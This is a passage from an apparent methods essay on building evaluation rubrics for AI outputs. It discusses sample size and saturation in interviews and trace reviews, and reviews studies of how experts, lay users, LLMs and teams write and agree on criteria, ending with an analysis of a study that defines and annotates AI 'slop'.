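People with similar experiences tend to give similar answers. Guest's team points out that it takes very few people to learn the local mayor's name, because everyone knows it, and many more to understand something on which experiences differ. The 60 women were in the same line of work and answered the same questions in the same order. If the interviewers had kept adding questions, the answers would have kept producing new codes. Even in this group, women who worked on a Nigerian campus needed their own codes, because they typically didn't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients.

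The argument that more varied groups need more interviews is convincing, but there is little direct evidence for it. Only three of the interview data sets in Hennink and Kaiser's review came from mixed groups. Two reached saturation at 16 interviews and one at nine, so the reviewers found no pattern. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, describe a study across four sites with the opposite result. Finding broad themes shared between sites took as few as 18 interviews in a more varied sample but 35 to 39 in more uniform ones. They want that result replicated before anyone relies on it.

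Interviews can also saturate early because they are shallow. If the tutoring analyst accepts "it's pretty helpful" as an answer and moves on, the third student will probably say nothing that the first two didn't. Wutich and colleagues call it dangerous to take this kind of saturation as proof that a sample was large enough.

### Objections to saturation

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject the concept of saturation for reflexive thematic analysis. They hold that analysts create themes, so they expect that another reading can always produce something new. On this view, analysts stop when they judge the analysis rich enough for its purpose.

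They also have an objection that applies to researchers who don't share this view. Coarse codes saturate quickly, and the process can be circular when an analyst takes the themes from the interview questions. Suppose the tutoring analyst asks everyone about pace, accuracy and tone, and then uses those topics as codes. The first interview will provide material for all three, so the analyst could report saturation after one student.

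Braun and Clarke suggest information power as an alternative. *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) introduced the concept, which holds that the more relevant information a sample contains, the fewer participants a study needs. The paper lists five things that affect the number needed: the aim of the study, how specific the sample is, the use of established theory, the quality of the dialogue and the strategy for analysis. A study of how students react when a chatbot gives away an answer needs fewer people than a study of good tutoring in general. Students who used the chatbot yesterday will also usually have more to say than students who tried it once last year.

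Information power is a good way to plan a study, but it doesn't give a number, so an outsider can't easily use it to show that a sample was too small. Saturation is easier to check, and Braun and Clarke accept that it can suit forms of thematic analysis that use a fixed codebook. A team that reports saturation should publish its codes with the count, so readers can see whether the codes were as broad as "tone".

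### The chance of seeing something at least once

Probability theory gives another way to think about sample size. Suppose a fraction $p$ of cases would reveal some criterion, where a case is one interview or one trace. The chance that a single random case does not reveal it is $1-p$. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of $n$ cases reveals it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

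$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of cases needed for a chosen probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 20% of people would raise a concern, it comes up among five interviewees with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, and among 19 with probability 0.99. Both are realistic sizes, since some rubric projects have relied on five experts per field and one relied on 19 experts in all. Rarer things take far more cases:

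| Share of cases that reveal it | Seen in 5 cases | Seen in 20 cases | Seen in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 299 |

A failure that occurs in 1% of traces therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random ones.

The same arithmetic shows that many stopping rules are weak. Someone reading traces might stop after 20 in a row with nothing new, but a failure that occurs in 5% of traces has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 random traces. If there are ten such failures and they occur independently, the chance that 20 traces contain all ten is about 1%.

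*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou et al., 2018) describes a rule in which researchers analyse an initial sample of, for example, ten interviews and stop once three more add nothing new. With 13 interviews, there is a 25% chance that a concern 10% of people would raise never comes up. The last three interviews are a weak test of whether the list of concerns is complete, because even a concern that 20% of people would raise is missing from all three about half the time.

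Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, let researchers choose how many interviews to check at a time and how much new information to treat as negligible. When they set the threshold for new information at 5% or less, six or seven interviews typically captured most of the themes in a homogeneous sample. The rule is at least explicit, so a reader who thinks it is too lax can say which setting should change.

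Hennink and Kaiser object to using formulas like this one to plan interview studies. Qualitative researchers rarely draw random samples, and they don't know how common a theme is before they start, so a formula can make a guess look scientific. This is a good reason not to use one to decide in advance that a study needs exactly 14 interviews. But after the interviews, a team can still decide how common a theme would have to be for missing it to matter, then use the formula to estimate how likely the study was to miss a theme that common.

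Weller and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, note that the same reasoning works for observations of behaviour as well as for themes in interviews. The assumptions are easier to meet with traces, because a company can draw traces at random from its logs but can only interview people who agree to talk.

### Why the formula is too optimistic for interviews

In the formula, $p$ is the share of people who would mention a concern in a way that the analyst notices. The share who have the concern may be much larger, because people leave out what they take for granted. A maths teacher might never say that the algebra has to be correct, because it wouldn't occur to the teacher that anyone might disagree. Guest's team also warns that a topic can matter to someone who never brings it up.

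Suppose 20% of people have a concern but only half of those would mention it. The chance of hearing about it from five interviewees is then 0.41, compared with 0.67 if everyone who had the concern mentioned it. With 19 interviewees, the chance is 0.86 instead of 0.99. Better questions make people more likely to mention a concern. For example, an interviewer who shows a teacher a reply with a wrong step in it will hear about correctness straight away.

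Recruitment through networks causes a separate problem, because friends and colleagues often have similar views. In an extreme case, 20 students come from five groups of four friends, and everyone in a group has the same concerns. These 20 interviews reveal no more concerns than five independent ones would, so the chance of hearing a concern held by 20% of students is 0.67 instead of 0.99. The transcripts would also become repetitive quickly, so the analyst would think the interviews had reached saturation.

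Traces can be correlated in the same way. If a team runs an agent ten times on each of ten tasks, it has 100 traces. But if a failure always occurs on 1% of tasks and never on the others, the team has only ten chances to see it. The probability of seeing it at least once is about 0.10, compared with 0.63 for 100 independent traces.

### Why it is too pessimistic for deliberately chosen cases

Theoretical sampling deliberately departs from random sampling, which can save a lot of work. In *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, Van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated populations in which sources of information hold different codes, and counted how many sources it took to observe every code at least once. The simulated researcher either picked sources at random, picked only sources that added at least one new code, or picked the source that added the most new codes at each step. Both deliberate strategies needed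 significantly fewer sources than random sampling. Real researchers will do worse than the simulated ones because they can't know in advance whether the next source will add a new code.

Evaluators can make good guesses about where to find failures. Suppose a tutoring chatbot loses track of the problem in 1% of conversations, but in 20% of those with more than 30 messages. A random sample of 20 conversations would have an 18% chance of including the failure, while a random sample of 20 long ones would have a 99% chance. An interviewer could similarly look for students who stopped using the chatbot, since they probably have complaints that satisfied users don't.

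This only works when the team reads traces where the failures occur. If it reads only long conversations, it may never see a failure that happens in the first reply, so it makes sense to also read some randomly chosen traces. The team also can't use the deliberately chosen traces to estimate how common a failure is, because a failure that appears in 20% of long conversations may not appear in 20% of all conversations.

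### Finding a criterion and estimating its weight

One good example is enough to add a criterion to the list. Estimating how often a fault occurs takes many more cases, because the estimate must be precise enough to distinguish similar rates, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases.

Fourteen randomly chosen interviewees are enough for a 95% chance of hearing a concern that 20% of people would raise. If three of the 14 raise it, the observed share is 21%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 48%. Estimating a share of about 20% to within five percentage points would take roughly 246 people. For a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, the team needs 299 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 1,500 to estimate its rate to within half a percentage point.

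Even a precise estimate of how often a code occurs doesn't show how much weight it should have in a rubric. Hennink and colleagues found that the rarer codes were as important for their research question as the common ones, and they warn against treating prevalence as importance. If 60% of students complain that the tutoring chatbot is slow and 3% report that it taught them something false, a rubric weighted by number of complaints would give speed 20 times as much weight as accuracy.

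A weight expresses how much one criterion matters compared with another, so people have to compare criteria to set it. They can rank two criteria directly or choose between two outputs that differ on both. Records of these choices are called preference data, and a team has to use them to estimate how strongly each criterion is associated with the choices.

Guest's team uses the heights and weights of American football players to show why studying associations requires larger samples. In a sample of 30 players, the relationship between height and weight fell just short of statistical significance. With twice as many players in the same proportions, it was highly significant. The team cites a recommendation of 60 to 120 cases for this kind of analysis, several times the 12 interviews it considers enough to describe the shared views of a homogeneous group.

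### People, outputs and groups

A rubric study selects people to interview, AI outputs to examine, and groups whose interests will count. Its report may give the size of only one of these three samples. A large sample of one kind does not make up for a gap in another.

Students can't report a fault that they don't recognize. If the tutoring chatbot praises an invalid step, a student may be pleased with the session, and 100 more interviews with pleased students won't reveal the problem. Someone who knows algebra could spot the error in a trace, but the trace wouldn't show that a student copied the answer and was stuck again the next evening. The team can learn that only by talking to the student.

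Even a very large sample can miss an objection if it leaves out the group that would raise it. Suppose half of all teachers would object that beginners need fully worked solutions, and no student or parent would mention this. Interviewing two teachers would give the team a 0.75 probability of hearing the objection. If the team interviews no teachers, $p$ is zero and the team won't hear it, whether it talks to 20 students or 2,000.

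Interviewing another group doesn't always add many codes. The Nigerian interviews added five codes to the existing 109, and Hennink's team needed only one new code when it moved on to patients who were still in care. But in both studies the second group had the same role as the first. Teachers and students have different roles in tutoring, and a teacher who is responsible for what a class learns over the year may want things from a chatbot that a student trying to finish homework doesn't.

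A team has to decide whose interests the rubric should serve, and therefore which groups should count, without a formula. It has to do this before measuring saturation, because a study of students alone can still reach saturation. For studies that compare groups, Guest's team suggests about 12 interviews per group. A tutoring team comparing students, parents and teachers would therefore plan for about 36 interviews, and would still need to read the traces.

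## How experts, users and teams write criteria

Once a team knows whom to consult, it has to get criteria from those people. Several research groups have observed people trying to say what they want from an AI output, which is often hard to do before they have seen one.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check a model's outputs automatically. The developer can start by writing criteria, asking GPT-4 to suggest them, or grading at least five outputs. After the developer edits the criteria, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each one, as short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. While GPT-4 works, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades and shows their coverage (the share of bad outputs they catch) and false failure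 rate (the share of good outputs they fail).

Shankar's team recruited nine practitioners through Twitter and gave each up to 40 minutes with the tool. The outputs came from a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence and not extract hashtags. The task was narrow and the instructions were plain, so the criteria should have been easy to state in advance.

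Five of the nine participants nevertheless wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of errors, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing every output that contained anything other than proper nouns, but after more grading, both wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. A third participant realized while grading that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, whereas a fourth accepted "Nike" as long as the hash sign was gone. Both got the same check, which only looked for the hash sign, so it matched the fourth participant's grades but not the third's.

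People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Drift causes trouble when a team uses the grades to tune a judge, because early and late grades may follow different standards. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge tuned to those grades would apply a rule the participant no longer believed in. Shankar's team compares this to teachers who change a marking scheme halfway through a pile of assignments and must regrade the first half.

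The team also argues that nobody can completely determine criteria before grading, and that criteria might keep changing even with more time. A study of nine people is enough to show that developers miss things in advance, but not that criteria never stop changing, since nobody had more than 40 minutes and only three went back for another round.

Letting people choose the criteria seemed to help in a separate test against SPADE, an earlier system that picks criteria without asking anyone. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On information extracted from medical calls, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. The comparison probably favors EvalGen, because the researchers chose its criteria and two of the researchers also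 graded the outputs.

### Dietitians, teachers, lay users and models

EvalGen's participants were developers working on a task that needs no professional training. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from five registered dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five LLMs. Five of the lay users had received professional help with their diet, and the other five had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

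Each interview lasted 90 minutes and covered three chatbot requests in the participant's field. The nutrition requests came from someone wondering whether a sweet breakfast cereal was a good choice for managing blood sugar, a woman with Crohn's disease, and a man who wanted to lose weight and gain muscle. In maths, one student asked for hints on a half-finished equation, another wanted feedback on a wrong solution, and a third asked when and why to use the quadratic formula.

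For each request, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria before seeing any replies. They then read three replies, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones. The five LLMs went through the same two steps. To analyse the results, three researchers each coded one or two interviews, reconciled their codes and applied them to the rest, adding codes as needed. They then grouped the codes into themes such as accuracy, clarity and tone.

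These criteria are typical of the differences they found:

| Request | Expert | Lay user | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing weight | "Should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting" | "Should contain examples of high protein, low sugar food options" | "The response advises against any potentially harmful or unsustainable diet plans" |
| Quadratic formula | "Should include the standard form of the equation" | "A brief intro to quadratic equations (a few sentences)" | "The response correctly states the quadratic formula" |

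The experts used professional knowledge that wasn't in the request. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost. The LLMs mostly restated the request in general terms. Their criterion about harmful diets leaves the judge to decide which diets are harmful, whereas the dietitian's names them. A judge that wrongly believed a diet was safe would pass a bad reply under the LLMs' criterion but fail it under the dietitian's.

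Szymanski's team also counted the criteria on each topic. The first number in the table is the average per participant or model before they saw the replies, and the second is the average number they refined or added afterwards.

| Topic | Experts | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Nutrition: asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
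| Nutrition: understandable output | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| Maths: mathematical concepts | 0.8, then 0.8 | 0, then 0 | 4.2, then 2.2 |
| Maths: visual formatting | 0, then 1.8 | 1.0, then 1.6 | 0, then 0.8 |

Before seeing any replies, the LLMs wrote twice as many criteria about dietary information as the dietitians did, so the number of criteria is a poor measure of the knowledge in them. The difference in criteria about follow-up questions is more informative. Dietitians wanted the chatbot to ask about things like a person's dietary history, and no LLM wrote a criterion of that kind. But each group had only five members, so one person who wrote five extra criteria would raise their group's average by one.

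All five lay maths users had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were also an odd stand-in for the teenagers in the scenarios. A 15-year-old stuck on fractions might care about different things.

### An expert's mistake

Experts can also write bad criteria. In the problem that the second maths student got wrong, two cars start at the same time from cities 120 miles apart and drive towards each other, one at 40 mph and the other at 60 mph. The student writes 40*t* = 60*t* and concludes that the cars meet after 2/3 of an hour. One teacher wanted the reply to say that the student had divided instead of subtracting.

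Subtracting gives 20*t* = 0, which would mean that the cars meet the moment they set off. The student's real mistake is the equation. Together the two cars cover 120 miles, so 40*t* + 60*t* = 120, and they meet after 1.2 hours, 48 miles from the first car's starting point. A reply that explained this without mentioning the division would fail the teacher's criterion, while a reply that told the student to subtract would pass.

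### Whether the finding about models still holds

Szymanski's team found that LLMs write generic criteria, but this is weak evidence about a current model with a careful prompt. The team deliberately used a minimal prompt, which asked for one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false. It included no examples of expert criteria and no instruction to think about what a professional would want. The human participants, however, had an interviewer who asked them what information a reply should include. The models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also several generations old, and the team warns that newer models may give different results.

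*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) has a model infer many candidate criteria from the task instructions and source documents, then select a usable subset. It concludes that ranking the candidates, rather than generating them, limits LLMs in building rubrics. One EvalGen user had a similar experience. GPT-4 suggested seven criteria, which seemed too many, but after deleting some, the user had everything they wanted.

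### What changed after people saw replies

Many of the criteria people added in the second phase were corrections. A dietitian who read a reply recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added a rule against both. A lay user in the maths group wrote "Should leave the student to finish the rest of the problem", which is close to the criterion the tutoring analyst took from the younger student's story. The LLMs' criteria mostly described what was already in the replies and did not address missing or faulty content. Three of the five LLMs had also written the replies, which may have made their criteria less critical.

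Some of the new criteria from experts and LLMs contradicted each other. One LLM's criterion required the reply about cereal to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian didn't want the reply to mention the term. For the student who had asked for hints, a teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step, but an LLM's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps. If a rubric included both criteria, every reply would fail at least one of them. To choose between them, a team would have to decide whether the student needs a complete explanation or a chance to try the next step.

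In other respects the groups became more alike. After reading a reply that opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that the verdict should come right away. Experts in both fields had written no criteria on visual formatting before they read the replies, but afterwards they averaged 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in maths. These counts only partly support the convergence that Szymanski's team describes. Experts moved towards the lay users, but the LLMs wrote more about formatting only in maths.

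Some convergence was inevitable because everyone had read the same three replies. A criterion inspired by those replies may also be useless for scoring. If every chatbot explains the quadratic formula under neat headings, a criterion about headings gives them all the same points. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a scoring tool called Attune, agrees that people should derive criteria from outputs, but argues that they also have to compare groups of outputs to find which criteria the outputs with the same score share and which ones separate high scores from low ones.

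### Learning, anchoring or noise

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they saw real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which people fit their criteria to the particular replies they read. A teacher has learned something if one reply helps them notice a fault that would matter in any reply. But a teacher who asks for bullet points only because the first good reply had them is anchoring, or relying too much on a starting point.

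The two developers in EvalGen who changed "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" may have realized that their rule was too strict for a messy task. Or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking the rule, in which case the rubric would have become easier because the model was bad.

There is some evidence that people's judgements can change for poor reasons. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated LLM outputs over three rounds. They relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and interpreted criteria differently as the rounds went on.

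Some apparent drift may also be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six came from an AI system. The seventh was written by people and was the same in both rounds, although the participants didn't know it would return.

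The two ratings of the unchanged idea had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59, where 1 means that everyone gave the same rating twice. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This result is too weak to establish the title's claim that judgement drifts, because people could also have been inconsistent in no particular direction. Zhang's team calculates that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was real.

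The relative importance that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. This is encouraging for rubrics because it suggests that priorities can stay the same even when individual scores fluctuate. But Zhang's team chose the eight qualities in advance, so participants could not add criteria the way EvalGen's users did.

Any team can repeat an unchanged item in a later round with little effort. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The gain from tuning disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. Without that idea, they might have credited the tuning with an improvement that came from a change in how people rated.

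Szymanski's interviews can't separate learning from anchoring, because all the participants wrote criteria first and then saw the same replies. Nobody revised their criteria without seeing any. An experiment could fill the gap by having 60 teachers write criteria for the tutoring chatbot and then assigning them at random to three groups:

- **Group A** reads long replies with headings, one of which praises an invalid step.
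- **Group B** reads short, plain replies that ask the student a question.
- **Group C** reads nothing but gets the same time to revise.

Groups A and B then swap replies and revise their criteria again. If Group C changes its criteria as much as the others, seeing replies isn't the main cause of the changes. If Group A asks for headings but drops the request after reading the plain replies, that suggests anchoring. If Group A adds a rule against praising invalid steps and keeps it, and Group B adds the same rule as soon as it sees the offending reply, that is probably learning.

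First impressions can last, so a criterion that remains after the swap could still be a mistake. The researchers would also need to check whether replies that meet the new criteria help students solve the next problem alone.

### Whether to write criteria before or after seeing outputs

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, so that professional standards come first. If the budget allows, experts would then review outputs for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute during ordinary usability tests. LLMs would write generic checks from the request alone and help people word their criteria. The team hasn't tested this workflow or whether criteria from any of these sources make scores more reliable.

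The engineer Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, the EvalGen paper's first author, give nearly the opposite advice in *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to questions from their course. They warn that if a detailed rubric is written first, reviewers who are busy checking each item can overlook problems that aren't on the list. They prefer reviewers to start with free-form notes on what looks wrong, then group the notes using steps borrowed from grounded theory (Husain and Shankar, 2025, *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*).

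The dietitians' counts partly support both sides. Before seeing replies, they wrote no criteria about whether the output was understandable, but afterwards they averaged 4.2, so a rubric written entirely in advance would have missed the topic. But they also averaged 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions before seeing a reply, and might not have thought of these if they had started with three replies that went straight to advice. Nobody in the study started with the replies, so that last point is a guess.

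A team can write criteria first and also draw them from notes on outputs. An expert can spend ten minutes writing criteria, put the list away, take free notes on a batch of outputs, and then compare the list with the notes. Anything that appears in only one of them is worth discussing.

Suggestions from a model can influence people in the same way as outputs. Seven of EvalGen's nine users asked GPT-4 for criteria before grading anything, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The suggestions may have been good, but people may also accept a plausible list as what they already had in mind. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a similar problem with scores. When people see a judge's assessment first and only have to confirm or change it, they usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. *AI Evals* recommends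 that a person annotate at least 30 traces before asking an AI agent for suggestions.

### How teams negotiate criteria

People can look at the same outputs and write opposite criteria. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people, mostly software engineers, 50 exchanges between patients and a chatbot that collects information for a hospital. One participant wrote that the chatbot shouldn't waste time on chit-chat such as saying it was sorry the patient felt unwell, but two others counted the same chit-chat as a good sign of empathy. Participants also found it much easier to spot a bad reply than to explain what was wrong with it.

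In a company, someone has to resolve such conflicts. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked in teams evaluating LLM outputs, including developers and experts in teaching. Five of the ten had worked on the same project. Three researchers analysed the transcripts thematically. The teams generally had a clear hierarchy in which a developer or project lead made the final decision about criteria.

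Developers often called in the experts only after the system worked reasonably well. The experts might then correct a bad reply and hand over both versions, leaving the developers to infer the rule behind the correction. According to one participant, the developers "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". A rubric made this way contains the criteria that are easy to satisfy or check, and it can produce good scores while leaving out the experts' hardest requirements.

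The experts wanted to consult colleagues about difficult cases, but two also wanted time to think before any group discussion. Thinking first is sensible because the first person to speak in a meeting can anchor everyone else's judgment.

Chiang's team then built a tool in which people propose changes to criteria, test them on examples and vote, while an administrator accepts or rejects the proposals. Four teaching experts wrote criteria alone for ten minutes, then used the tool together for half an hour. They spent the first ten minutes of that merging their lists and agreeing on vocabulary. At first they didn't want an administrator because, as one said, "we're all equal", but they soon appointed one. Some expected the administrator to decide which criteria to include, whereas the administrator saw the job as purely logistical.

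The group wrote seven criteria, and one participant estimated that each member would have written only two or three alone. The members had few disagreements, but they were from the same university and profession and had what one of them called a "shared ethos". A group of teachers, students and software developers would probably find it harder to agree.

The tool also tries to classify each disagreement as one of meaning, mental models, information, goals or taste. This would be useful because better wording can fix a difference of meaning but not a difference of goals. However, the categories are hard to tell apart. When two of the researchers independently labelled 40 invented proposals, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, and close to zero or negative for the other three. The researchers then settled on reference labels by discussion, and an LLM given full definitions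 and examples reached between 0.23 and 0.61 against them. Chiang and colleagues call this a positive validation, which overstates the result.

### One owner or many

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to avoid most of this negotiation by appointing one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who reviews the outputs and has the final say on quality. For a mental health chatbot, the expert might be a psychologist. The expert can take advice, but having one person decide prevents conflicting labels and keeps the work from stalling. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

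They make an exception for large organizations and for companies that work across several fields or cultures. Annotators there should label the same examples independently, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and add a rule for each disputed case. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

The advice is plausible, though it comes from experience with many companies and not from a study that compared one owner with several. A single expert can change a criterion and regrade the affected outputs within hours, which helps when criteria drift. The reflexive view that an analyst's own perspective is a resource also supports letting one knowledgeable person code the material. The teams that Chiang's group studied usually ended up with one person in charge, so a team that doesn't name an owner may get one anyway, quite possibly a developer who doesn't know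 the field.

The case for involving several people is strongest for finding criteria. As with interviews, five teachers are much more likely than one to raise a concern that only a minority of teachers share. If the teacher who told the student to subtract had been the maths rubric's only owner, perhaps nobody would have noticed the mistake, and a judge could have applied it to thousands of replies.

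A single owner also hides disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* warns that even with several raters, keeping only the most common label conceals how divided they were. With one rater, the team never learns whether others would have objected. If the hospital's benevolent dictator dislikes chit-chat, the rubric will penalize sympathy, and perfect agreement between the judge and the dictator will look like success.

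The number of people needed therefore depends on the decision. Several experts and users should write criteria independently before any discussion, because extra people add the most at this stage. One owner can then merge the lists, fix the wording and keep the rules consistent. The owner shouldn't decide alone whether patients prefer sympathy or speed, because that isn't a question of wording or expertise. The hospital could ask patients, or use different rubrics for an emergency department and a counselling service.

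A single owner's grades should also be checked against their own earlier ones. Zhang's researchers often disagreed with their own earlier judgements after a few weeks, and an owner who grades alone has no colleague to point this out. The owner could regrade 20 old outputs every month without seeing the earlier grades. If many grades change, the owner should find out whether the criteria have changed or the grading was careless before anyone tunes a judge to either set of grades.

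## Two expert-built rubrics: AI slop and HealthBench

The tutoring analyst took criteria from interviews, whereas the dietitians and maths teachers in Szymanski's study wrote their own. Researchers have used both methods on a larger scale. One team coded experts' definitions of AI "slop" and gave the codes to copy-editors. OpenAI had physicians write the scoring items for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

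### Nineteen definitions of slop

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that reads as if an AI wrote it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to define it. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two in engineering, two in linguistics and one in philosophy. All but one had at least three years' experience in their field.

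The paper's abstract calls these interviews, but its method section describes an anonymous written survey, so nobody could ask a follow-up question. Eight of the 19 respondents had never come across "slop" as a word for AI output but still had to define it. An interviewer could have shown them a few passages and asked what was wrong with each.

Some answers about slop by human writers also needed a follow-up. One respondent mentioned text "hastily written without critical thoughts", which describes how the writer worked, so an interviewer would have asked how a reader can tell. Another wouldn't call a first draft slop, but objected to the "brazen publishing" of text that wastes a reader's time. By that definition, a paragraph could be slop on a website but not in a drafts folder, so an annotator who sees only the paragraph can't apply it.

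Shaib's team coded the answers inductively, which means that the codes came from the answers and not from a list made in advance. The team collected key terms until no new codes appeared, which gave 15 codes, and then merged those that overlapped. "Vagueness", for example, went into "information density". Eleven codes remained, and after a pilot the team grouped them into seven final codes under three themes:

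| Theme | Final code | Parts, with the number of experts who raised each |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | density (5) |
| | Relevance | relevance (9) |
| Information quality | Factuality | factuality (7) |
| | Bias | bias (2) |
| Style quality | Structure | repetition (7), templatedness (2) |
| | Coherence | coherence (6) |
| | Tone | verbosity (5), fluency (4), tone (3), word complexity (1) |

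Merging made the list easier to use but blurred some of the codes. Two annotators can both mark a sentence for "tone" when one finds it long-winded and the other finds it full of jargon. A long-winded sentence could also count as low density, which the annotators' guide defines as text that is "verbose but conveys little actual information".

The claim of saturation is weak too. The team had a fixed batch of answers, so it couldn't choose new respondents to test a category, as a grounded theorist would. Only one expert mentioned word complexity. If one expert in 20 would mention a feature, a sample of 19 had a 38% chance of missing it, so the list probably lacks a few features of this kind.

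### What the copy-editors did

For the pilot, Shaib's team hired five professional copy-editors, who each annotated the same ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. They first decided whether a text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned at least one code to each passage. Afterwards they met to compare their work. Most disagreements were about terms and strategy, such as whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar, and whether to mark every fault or only the worst.

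Three of the five went on to the main study, where each annotated 71 news articles and 41 answers. The news set mixed articles by people with articles by AI models, some of which were instructed to hide the usual signs of AI writing. All three annotated the same 45 articles and ten answers, which the team used to measure agreement between them.

The annotators agreed most on where the problems were. Pairwise span precision, the share of one annotator's highlighted text that another also highlighted, was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the calculation counts a text in which neither annotator highlighted anything as perfect agreement. The third annotator highlighted 10.2 passages per text, against 4.8 and 3.1 for the other two, so some overlap was likely whatever the others chose.

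The annotators hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Kappa was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs, and AC1 was 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. The annotators labelled 36% of texts as slop on average, which doesn't fit Shaib and colleagues' suggestion that kappa looks poor because slop was uncommon. Two people who each flagged 36% of texts at random would agree on 54% of them, and the pair with a kappa of 0.01 did hardly better than chance. Agreement was somewhat higher on news alone, where AC1 reached 0.42 for one pair. *SlopBench* (2026), a later benchmark, quotes only the news figures when it describes the study.

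The team measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of codes overlap. After three rounds of guided discussion, alpha was 0.37 for information utility, 0.37 for style quality and 0.44 for information quality. According to the paper, such values are normal when annotators can apply many codes at once. They are still well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

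The figures for single codes depend heavily on the coefficient:

| Code | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Density | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Shaib's team is too generous in treating the four codes with an AC1 above 0.5 as dependable. For density, the first two annotators had an AC1 of 0.94 because they hardly ever used the code. Their AC1 with the third annotator, who used it often, was only 0.23 and 0.30. In discussion, the annotators attributed such differences to editing style.

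### Why all seven codes predict the verdict

Shaib's team then tested whether the codes explain the overall verdict. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict the annotators' slop verdicts from their codes. All seven codes were significant positive predictors, with the largest coefficients for relevance (0.06), density (0.05) and tone (0.05). For news alone, the significant codes were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. For the search answers, which averaged 55 words, they were factuality and structure, which is plausible because such short answers leave little room to ramble.

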